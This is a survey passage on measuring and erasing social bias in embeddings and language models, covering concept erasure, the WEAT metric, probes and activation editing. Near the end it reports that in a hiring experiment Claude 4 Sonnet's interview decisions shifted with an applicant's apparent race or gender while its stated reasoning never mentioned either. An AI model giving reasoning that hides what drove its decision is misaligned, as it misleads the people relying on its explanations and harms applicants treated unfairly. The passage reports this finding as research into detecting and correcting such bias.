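*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes other words' nearest neighbours less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group of words equals its score for the group's average vector, so if male and female words have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average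 score. The paper proves that no linear classifier can then beat a constant answer on any convex loss, the kind of error measure people normally use to train such classifiers. Equal averages are also necessary for this guarantee.

Of the many edits that would do this, the LEACE method finds the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the group averages, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, it removes one direction.

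### What the linear guarantee leaves open

Two groups of words can have equal averages and still be perfectly distinguishable. Suppose that, in some direction, half the female words have the value 1 and half have −1, while every male word has 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from training on this value. But checking whether the absolute value is above 0.5 sorts every word correctly. Even a plain cut-off at 0.5 is right for three quarters of the words if the groups are equally large. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about convex losses and not the number of correct answers.

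Real embeddings contain patterns that linear classifiers miss. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to guessing, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

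He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe two more gaps. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit, so new vectors may still leak some linear information. It also applies to the whole population and not to groups within it. Suppose a set of biographies contains only nurses and engineers, and 80% of the women but 20% of the men are nurses. A number that is 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so linear erasure can't leave it as it is. One way to equalize the averages and still separate the professions is this:

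| | Nurse | Engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Across the whole set, a linear classifier can learn nothing about gender from this number. Among the nurses alone, it identifies every man.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. When profession and gender are associated, no edit can hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each profession unless it also removes the linear information about profession. They tested LEACE on photographs of faces, and it left attributes readable within groups for all four image models they tried. Their alternative version of LEACE hides the attribute from linear classifiers within each group, but people can still guess it from the group. With the biographies, a reader could still infer that a nurse is probably a woman, but could not use a linear classifier to pick out the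 male nurses.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports similar evidence from text. On a collection of biographies, most erasure methods met the linear requirement but still leaked a good deal of gender information within professions. Many also left substantial information that nonlinear classifiers could use.

### Erasure against any classifier

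A stronger standard requires the edited vectors to share no information with gender, so that no classifier of any kind can beat guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this perfect erasure, and derives when it is possible and how much other information can survive it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that an ideal method could keep everything unrelated to the concept. The proof requires that the edited vector be independent of the concept, and that the two together be enough to rebuild the original input exactly.

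This is much harder to achieve in practice. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in an encrypted form that an eraser couldn't find. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier methods were still vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Their method erases the concept gradually, which lets them measure how much useful information is lost at each step. Vectors from more capable models, which keep different properties better separated, lost less.

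In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) removed gender information from GloVe word embeddings by making the whole distributions of male, female and neutral words match, not only their averages. They first applied LEACE, then searched for a projection that made the groups as hard to tell apart as possible. With 125 dimensions left, a neural network's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

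The edited vectors were also less useful. Their correlation with people's ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. A measure of how far each word kept its old neighbours was 0.76, on a scale where unchanged vectors score 1 and random ones score 0.5. Hard debiasing had barely changed the similarity scores of the word2vec vectors, but it had also left most of the gender information in place.

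The 51.8% result is strong evidence that the kind of network Saillenfest and Lemberger trained cannot recover the gender labels, but it does not prove that other kinds cannot. They derived the labels from each word's position along the gender direction in the original vectors, so the test measures how well a network can recover a word's old gender score. It would not detect any association with gender that the score had never captured.

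## Whether embedding scores predict bias in applications

People who debias embeddings usually want the software built on them to treat people more fairly. They assume that lowering a score such as WEAT also lowers application bias, a difference in how a finished system treats or serves different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its extension to sentences, but knew of no study that had confirmed this assumption. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they tested it on software for coreference resolution (deciding whom a pronoun refers to) and for hate speech detection.

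### Precision and recall gaps

A hate speech detector can make two kinds of mistake: it can flag a harmless tweet or miss a hateful one. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the detector flags. To measure bias, researchers subtract one group's figure from another's, as in this invented example:

| | Tweets about men | Tweets about women |
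|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Hateful tweets flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Precision | 80 / 100 = 80% | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Recall | 80 / 100 = 80% | 90 / 100 = 90% |

Subtracting the women's figures from the men's gives a precision gap of 20 points and a recall gap of −10 points. The detector catches more of the abuse aimed at women than at men, but it also censors more harmless tweets about women.

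For coreference, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used WinoBias, a set of test sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Half the sentences fit gender stereotypes about jobs, and the other half swap the pronouns. The gap is the system's precision or recall on the first half minus the same measure on the second.

### Raising and lowering the bias

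Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on Wikipedia for coreference and on tweets for hate speech detection. They then used two methods to make less biased and more biased versions. One removed sentences from the training text, either stereotypical ones such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to lower the bias, or ones that go against the stereotype to raise it. The other, Attract-Repel, moved the trained vectors, for example by pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" or pulling the two together. They avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves words clustered by gender.

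For each version, the team computed the WEAT effect size, trained a new system on the vectors and measured its gaps. They did this for hundreds of systems. The English tests compared career with family words, mathematics with arts, and science with arts. The team wrote new lists for Spanish because nearly all the science and arts nouns in the existing translation were grammatically feminine. They also added a test of bias against migrants.

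Higher WEAT scores clearly went with wider gaps in only one setting, not in all of them as the assumption implies. That setting was English coreference with word2vec, where the correlations were moderate and positive for both precision and recall. With fastText, the same task showed no significant correlation. FastText builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so changing one word's associations also affects other words, which may make its bias harder to control.

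In English hate speech detection, WEAT scores showed no overall relationship with bias in the application. When the two methods of changing the embeddings' bias were considered separately, the recall gap rose with WEAT after Attract-Repel but fell as WEAT rose after changes to the training text. In Spanish, neither gender nor migrants showed a positive correlation overall, and for gender with fastText, WEAT had a moderate negative correlation with the precision gap.

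Even the choice of embedding method could reverse a gap. Before any changes to the embeddings, the English detectors that used fastText had 10 points more precision on tweets targeting men than on tweets targeting women, while those that used word2vec had 4 points less. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it useful for describing texts.

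### Whether both tests measured the same bias

The WEAT lists test whether embeddings associate women with the arts, while WinoBias tests whether a coreference system assumes that secretaries are women. A system could have one bias without the other. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the English experiment with word lists taken from the application tests. For coreference, they used the WinoBias occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of tweets about or by each group.

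The experiments used 45 embeddings built to have different amounts of bias. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the precision and recall gaps, for word2vec and fastText together.

| Application test | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.20 to 0.24 |

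The coreference result seriously challenges the claim that embedding scores don't predict bias in applications. With the right words, the scores predicted bias well for both kinds of embedding. But when Katô and Miyao used the standard word lists, they found no correlation even for word2vec, where Goldfarb-Tarrant's team had found a moderate one.

Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to change the embeddings, which limits what the high correlations mean. They moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from gendered words, measured those same words, and then tested a system on sentences that contain them. The results are good evidence that a coreference system uses the association between "physician" and "he", but weaker evidence that WEAT could identify the fairer of two ordinary embeddings, which would differ much less. Even with a WEAT score of zero, a system using one of the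 embeddings still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

Hate speech detection probably differs because a tweet's meaning depends on more than its individual words. A hateful word can appear in a harmless tweet, so its position in the embedding is a poor predictor of how the detector will classify the whole text. Katô and Miyao suggested this explanation but did not test it.

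### The same question for language models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared internal measures of bias with measures of bias in applications across 19 language models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. One internal measure was a version of WEAT for words in sentences, and the other used the probabilities of words in a blank. The application measures covered toxicity detection and the tone of text that the models wrote. The 24 correlations, which covered gender, race and religion, ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only 11 were positive. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can easily miss a modest relationship.

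Matching the measures also helped when Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with words typical of toxic and harmless comments. Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose, and the one between gender bias and toxicity in generated text went from 0.21 to 0.91. Many of the others were still not significant.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, changed the bias inside one model, RoBERTa, instead of comparing different models. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) for particular tasks. One task was to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured internal bias by how much more probability the model assigned to "she" than to "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", and application bias by comparing recall for women and men in each occupation.

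Debiasing lowered the internal score but hardly changed the classifier, which was about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon if the surgeon was male, however strong the debiasing was. Even when the pre-trained model was replaced with random numbers before fine-tuning, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern.

In the unmodified model, internal and application biases had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations, but Steed and colleagues attribute most of this to a common cause. Both the original training text and the biographies reflect who does which job, so the two biases can agree without one producing the other. In their regression, a 10% rise in the share of women among an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. A change in the internal score as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses went with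 only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

Pre-training can still matter. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the biographies also had little effect. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the team deleted every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. The pre-trained model still treated "gay" on its own as toxic, whereas a model without pre-training lost the original pattern of bias.

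Other studies found a stronger link between internal bias and bias in applications. According to Steed and colleagues, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) showed that an extra round of training to reduce bias can make a model less biased on later tasks. Many people now adapt a model by writing instructions in a prompt. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews this research and reports stronger links between internal and application bias with prompts than with fine-tuning. That is plausible, since a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and so can't overwrite what it has learned.

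*Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies conflicted partly because they used different measures for internal bias and bias in applications, and it uses a single measure of occupational bias for both. This makes the comparison fairer but also makes the internal measure more like an output test. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers now sometimes treat task performance as a property of the model itself, so "internal" can mean something quite different from a WEAT score.

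*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) found that a bias score computed from a model's internal representations correlated positively with every output-based measure it tried on two Gemma 2 models, and almost perfectly with one of those measures. The paper computed the correlations separately for each model, so they suggest that the score can show which biases are strongest within a model, but they don't test whether it can show which of two models is fairer.

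### How much noise can explain

A poor correlation could simply mean that the measures are noisy. A standard formula from statistics shows how large this effect can be:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. If two biases have a true correlation of 0.8 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. WEAT scores are sensitive to word choice and frequency, so their reliability is probably low.

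Tests of bias in applications also have problems. When Cao and colleagues raised the setting that controls how varied GPT-2's text is, the share of its sentences classed as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. They also found that some of the prompts about religion were themselves toxic, and removing these changed one correlation from −0.42 to 0.11. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that ten output-based tests ranked ten of the most advanced models differently. No internal score can agree with all the application tests if they disagree with each other.

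Noise is only part of the explanation, though. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't easily explain moderate correlations in opposite directions, such as those in English hate speech detection. It also doesn't explain why changing RoBERTa's internal bias had so little effect on the classifier.

Matching the measures also has a drawback. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in classifying biographies when both were computed on the same biographies. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure was computed on a different dataset. An internal score that predicts bias only when computed on the application's own data saves an auditor little work, since the auditor could use that data to test the application directly.

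### Embeddings that rank documents

Embeddings are still in wide use, but many now represent whole documents instead of single words. A text-embedding model turns a search query and each document into vectors, and a search program ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. In the systems discussed so far, another model was trained to use the vectors, but here the cosine similarity determines the ranking, so an association in the vectors can affect people directly.

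Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested résumé screening for bias using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put different names on the same résumés. The first names were typical of Black or White men or women, and the surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They used three open models, all built on Mistral-7B, to compare the résumés with the job descriptions. For each job, they selected the closest 10% of résumés and checked whether some groups appeared more often than others.

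The table gives the share of tests in which each group had a statistically significant advantage. There were 27 tests for each comparison, one for every combination of model and occupation. (The 8.6% in the first row is not a possible share of 27, so the figures for race may combine several cut-offs.)

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
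| Male, female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White male, White female names | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White female, Black female names | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black female, Black male names | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White male, Black male names | 100% | 0% |
| White, Black names of similar frequency | 22.2% | 51.9% |

Only the names differed, so they must have caused the differences in ranking. The percentages measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was. Testing race and gender separately would have missed the worst result, which was for Black men.

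The result in the last row reverses the one in the first. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black male names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used names of similar frequency, Black names had the advantage more often. Van Loon's team had found a similar problem with WEAT scores for tweets. A low ranking could come from racial associations or from the rarity of a name. The difference may not matter to a job applicant, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the model, since removing racial associations might leave the effect of rarity untouched.

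The preferences also did not follow the usual occupational stereotypes. One model favoured women's names in some occupations, including engineering, although women make up only 15% of American workers in the study's engineering category. A test of whether "engineer" is closer to "he" or "she" would probably have wrongly predicted a preference for men's names.

Commercial models are sensitive to names too. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that text-embedding models, including two from OpenAI, gave more weight to shared names than to shared plots when comparing stories. Swinger and colleagues' results for word embeddings suggest that removing names from résumés may not be enough to prevent bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found that all nine models it tested, including OpenAI's, encoded substantial information about gender.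 Deleting explicitly gendered words from biographies did not remove all of it.

Some new audits still measure only the vectors. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compares men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions and counts a higher average cosine between them as less bias. This score can mislead on its own, because a model that gives all texts similar vectors would score well even if it placed women's biographies slightly further than men's from every job description, which is enough to change a ranking.

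Gender encoded in embeddings also matters when an organization trains a model on its past decisions, as in Gonen and Goldberg's example of a résumé classifier that learns to favor men. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), researchers used an OpenAI model to embed the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts of applicants for admission. Given the vectors for one woman and one man, a linear model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

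## Reading associations inside language models

A word embedding has one vector for "nurse", so a researcher only has to compute its cosine with "she" once. A language model starts with a similar table of vectors but then passes them through layers, each of which adjusts a word's vector based on the words around it. "Nurse" therefore has a different vector in every sentence, and at every layer within the same sentence. The smaller version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, each of which represents a word with 768 numbers.

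A word's vector changes with the sentence it appears in, so there is no single vector to test. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) points out that if a WEAT has five words in each of its four lists and each word appears in just two sentences, there are 1,048,576 ways to pick one vector per word. Each can give a different effect size.

### Adapting the association test

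Researchers first tried keeping the sentence fixed. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put the WEAT words into templates with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "There is love". In their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), the model turns each sentence into one vector, and the usual WEAT formula compares the vectors. The table gives some of the SEAT effect sizes, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. ELMo and GPT are language models from 2018, and the GloVe column is based on the average of the word vectors in each sentence.

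| Test | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American, African American names: pleasantness | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male, female names: career and family | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues warn that the newer models' lower scores don't show that they are less biased, because the test can detect a bias but can't show that there is none. The flower scores fell too, so the test may work less well on these models. Some results were also erratic. In BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for the link between men and mathematics but 0.14 for the link between men and science, although the two stereotypes are nearly the same. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may affect the models' vectors more than their plain wording suggests, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for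 such vectors. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) kept the templates but compared the vectors of the words themselves instead of those of whole sentences.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, gave up on cosines. BERT learned by filling in blanks, so they asked it for probabilities. To measure how strongly it links "he" with "programmer", they compared two sentences:

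score = log [ P("he" in "___ is a programmer") / P("he" in "___ is a ___") ]

Dividing by the second probability corrects for how likely "he" is in that position anyway. The bias is the score for "he" minus the score for "she". Suppose "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers that of "she" from 0.10 to 0.05. The scores are then 0.41 and −0.69, and the bias is 1.10. The formula resembles the pointwise mutual information behind skip-gram, but uses the model's probabilities instead of counts.

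Kurita and colleagues ran five of the original tests on BERT. They found no significant bias with WEAT, but found significant bias in every test with their own score, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13. The contrast is less clear than these results suggest, because WEAT's effect sizes were not small (0.50 to 1.00) and the two methods used different target words. For their own score, they used a few common words, such as "black" and "white" in place of first names, because many of the original target words made the template sentences ungrammatical, which led to low probabilities.

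They then scored lists of job titles, skills and character traits. BERT linked 88.5% of the well-paid job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she", along with 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones. The similar results for positive and negative traits suggest a general lean towards "he" that the division doesn't remove, so the job title figure is hard to interpret.

Guo and Caliskan accepted that the effect size varies with the sentence and set out to measure the variation. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes real sentences containing each WEAT word from Reddit comments, picks one sentence per word at random, and computes the effect size from the resulting vectors. It does this 10,000 times and reports a weighted average:

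| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments, weapons: pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European American, African American names: pleasantness | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male, female names: career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Science, arts: male and female terms | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

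Every figure in the table is statistically significant, but with 10,000 samples even very small effects usually are. In another test, an effect of 0.02 in BERT had a p-value below one in ten million. The choice of sentences can also change a score more than one would expect from the significance test. BERT's score for science and arts was −0.07 with freshly drawn sentences and 0.17 with a fixed set that Guo and Caliskan used for all four models.

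They concluded that GPT-2 was the least biased of the models, perhaps because its vectors depend most on context, which weakens general stereotypes. But in the same test, GPT-2 associated pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments. It seems more likely that the test works poorly on GPT-2 than that the model is free of bias.

### How far the tests agreed

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran all these methods and found that part of the confusion came from a programming error in the SEAT code for ELMo, which had fetched vectors for characters instead of words. Fixing it changed ELMo's effect size for names and careers from −0.38 to 1.38. The 2019 study of words within templates had the same fault because it built on the same code.

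Husse and Spitz then ran eight bias tests with each method and correlated the scores. OPT and BLOOM are two larger models from 2022.

| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors, word vectors in templates | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Sentence vectors, CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Word vectors in templates, CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

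The methods agree well on ELMo and fairly well on BLOOM, but they mostly don't agree on BERT, the model most of them were designed for. On BERT, the probability score of Kurita and colleagues had correlations between −0.14 and 0.23 with the other three. With only eight tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, so these low correlations are weak evidence of real disagreement and no evidence of agreement. In 2022, someone measuring bias in BERT could get different answers from different methods.

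### Probes

Cosine tests rely on the assumption that an association shows up as closeness between vectors. A probe, which is a small classifier, requires a weaker assumption. Researchers train it on activations from sentences labelled with a property, such as the gender of the person described, and then test it on new sentences.

The classifier also learns during training, so a probe trained on sentences about Mary and John might succeed by memorizing which names are female. It would then use nothing from the model except the identity of the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "cat" might always be number 17,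 and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The random labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with only 10 inner units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The probes are about equally accurate, but the ordinary neural network could have reached most of its 97.3% by memorizing. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to matter. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Control tasks are still a standard precaution, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on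 the inner workings of AI models, recommends them as a baseline.

A selective probe is good evidence that the model encodes a property, but not that the model uses it in a given decision. A model that ranks job applicants may encode their gender only because it needs to choose between "he" and "she" when it writes.

### Deleting the information and watching the model

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and see whether the model behaves differently. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted six grammatical and other properties from BERT's last layer using iterative nullspace projection, the erasure method that had removed gender from GloVe vectors. They then checked how well BERT could still name the words in a sentence. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%. For comparison, they deleted the same number of directions at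 random.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
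| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the last two rows, a probe could read phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting that information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information, by contrast, did far more harm than deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage caused by deletion.

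In this experiment, the words BERT had to predict were visible in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, so that BERT had to predict them from context, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. BERT may also use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last one.

Deletion can remove more than the intended property. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of 768 directions. Deleting as many random directions did nearly as much damage, so the result shows little about whether the model uses grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment with two newer erasure methods. These hid the properties from linear probes about as well but disturbed the model much less, which suggests that some of the original damage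 was a side effect of the erasure method.

A deletion can also remove too little, because many researchers delete only the single direction their probe found. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a new probe trained after such a deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. One task was to track whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. For example, if a model stores the answer twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number, deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first number, even though the information is still there. If it relies on the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model didn't need the answer.

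Gonen and Goldberg had found the same weakness in debiased word vectors, which still encoded gender after the gender direction was removed. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size. Some of those models had seemed unaffected by the single deletion. A deletion test therefore needs a newly trained probe to check that the information is gone, and a random deletion to check that the damage is specific to removing that information. Even then, a property could survive in a form that linear probes miss.

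### Units that change their meaning

Probes find only what someone has labelled. Another approach is to pick a unit inside the model, look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and work out what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For unit 221, the shared pattern depended on the source of the text. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so on these alone the unit would seem to detect songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from novels were about people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

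Unit 221 was not unusual, since units showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, or sentences drawn at random. Both readers saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, 82% of those from random directions, and 14% of those drawn at random.

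The explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest ones in any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one have little to do with the furthest in another. Some directions did keep a consistent meaning, with certain words becoming steadily more or less common along them in more than one collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, and they warn that directions used to measure or reduce bias need the same check.

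The warning also applies to sparse autoencoders, which became a popular tool for reading language models in the 2020s. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognizable thing. Subramanian and colleagues used an early version of the idea to make their readable word vectors in 2017. The method needs no labels, so it can find associations that an auditor didn't think to look for. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of such directions from one of its Claude models. But researchers usually name a direction by reading the passages that activate it most, and the same practice made unit 221 look like a song detector. Confidence in the method fell in 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that plain linear probes were better at detecting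 harmful requests and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Researchers still use them to explore models. Jiang, for example, cites a study that used them to compare two network designs. They are best treated as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by checking whether the model uses the associations.

### Editing race and gender in a hiring model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that reading a model's activations can help with bias. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over four wordings of that instruction.

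With a bare prompt, the instructions against bias worked, and interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instructions against bias were still in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

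Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause, made little difference. It was also hard to predict when a gap would appear. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either. In the terms used for the hospital's ranking tool, the models used the information without stating it.

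To remove the effect, they edited the activations of four open models while the models were running. They began with a separate set of short, artificial scenarios and, at each layer, averaged the activations for texts about each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled and set to length 1, gives a direction u. The edit then moves every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

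new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose activations for texts about White applicants average 3 along the direction u, and those for texts about Black applicants average 1. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 or 1.3 to the midpoint, 2, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. It does this for race and gender at every word and every layer. Hard debiasing set the gender component to zero instead. Karvonen and Marks also tried zeroing, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

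After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The models also kept most of their abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, though Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings where there had been no bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8%. These results make it unlikely that the gaps closed only because the edit made the models worse at judging résumés.

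Another experiment replaced the names on the résumés with membership of a college's alumni network, either at Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap, even though it came from scenarios that never involved these colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges differ in more than race, but the result counts against the worry that the race direction merely reflects how common certain names are. That worry had complicated both the tweet study by van Loon and colleagues and the résumé rankings by Wilson and Caliskan. The experiment also provides the test on different data that Bolukbasi and colleagues called for. Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on two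 smaller models, that removed about half of the racial bias but carried over poorly from one prompt format to another.

The experiment is evidence that the models used the information the name conveyed, and did not only encode it, because changing the name changed the decision. Changing the activations along u stopped this effect, so the information reached the decision largely through those directions. A probe alone could not have shown that the models used the information or how it reached the decision. If the models also encoded race with the bare prompt, a probe would have found it there too, even though the decisions were then almost even-handed.

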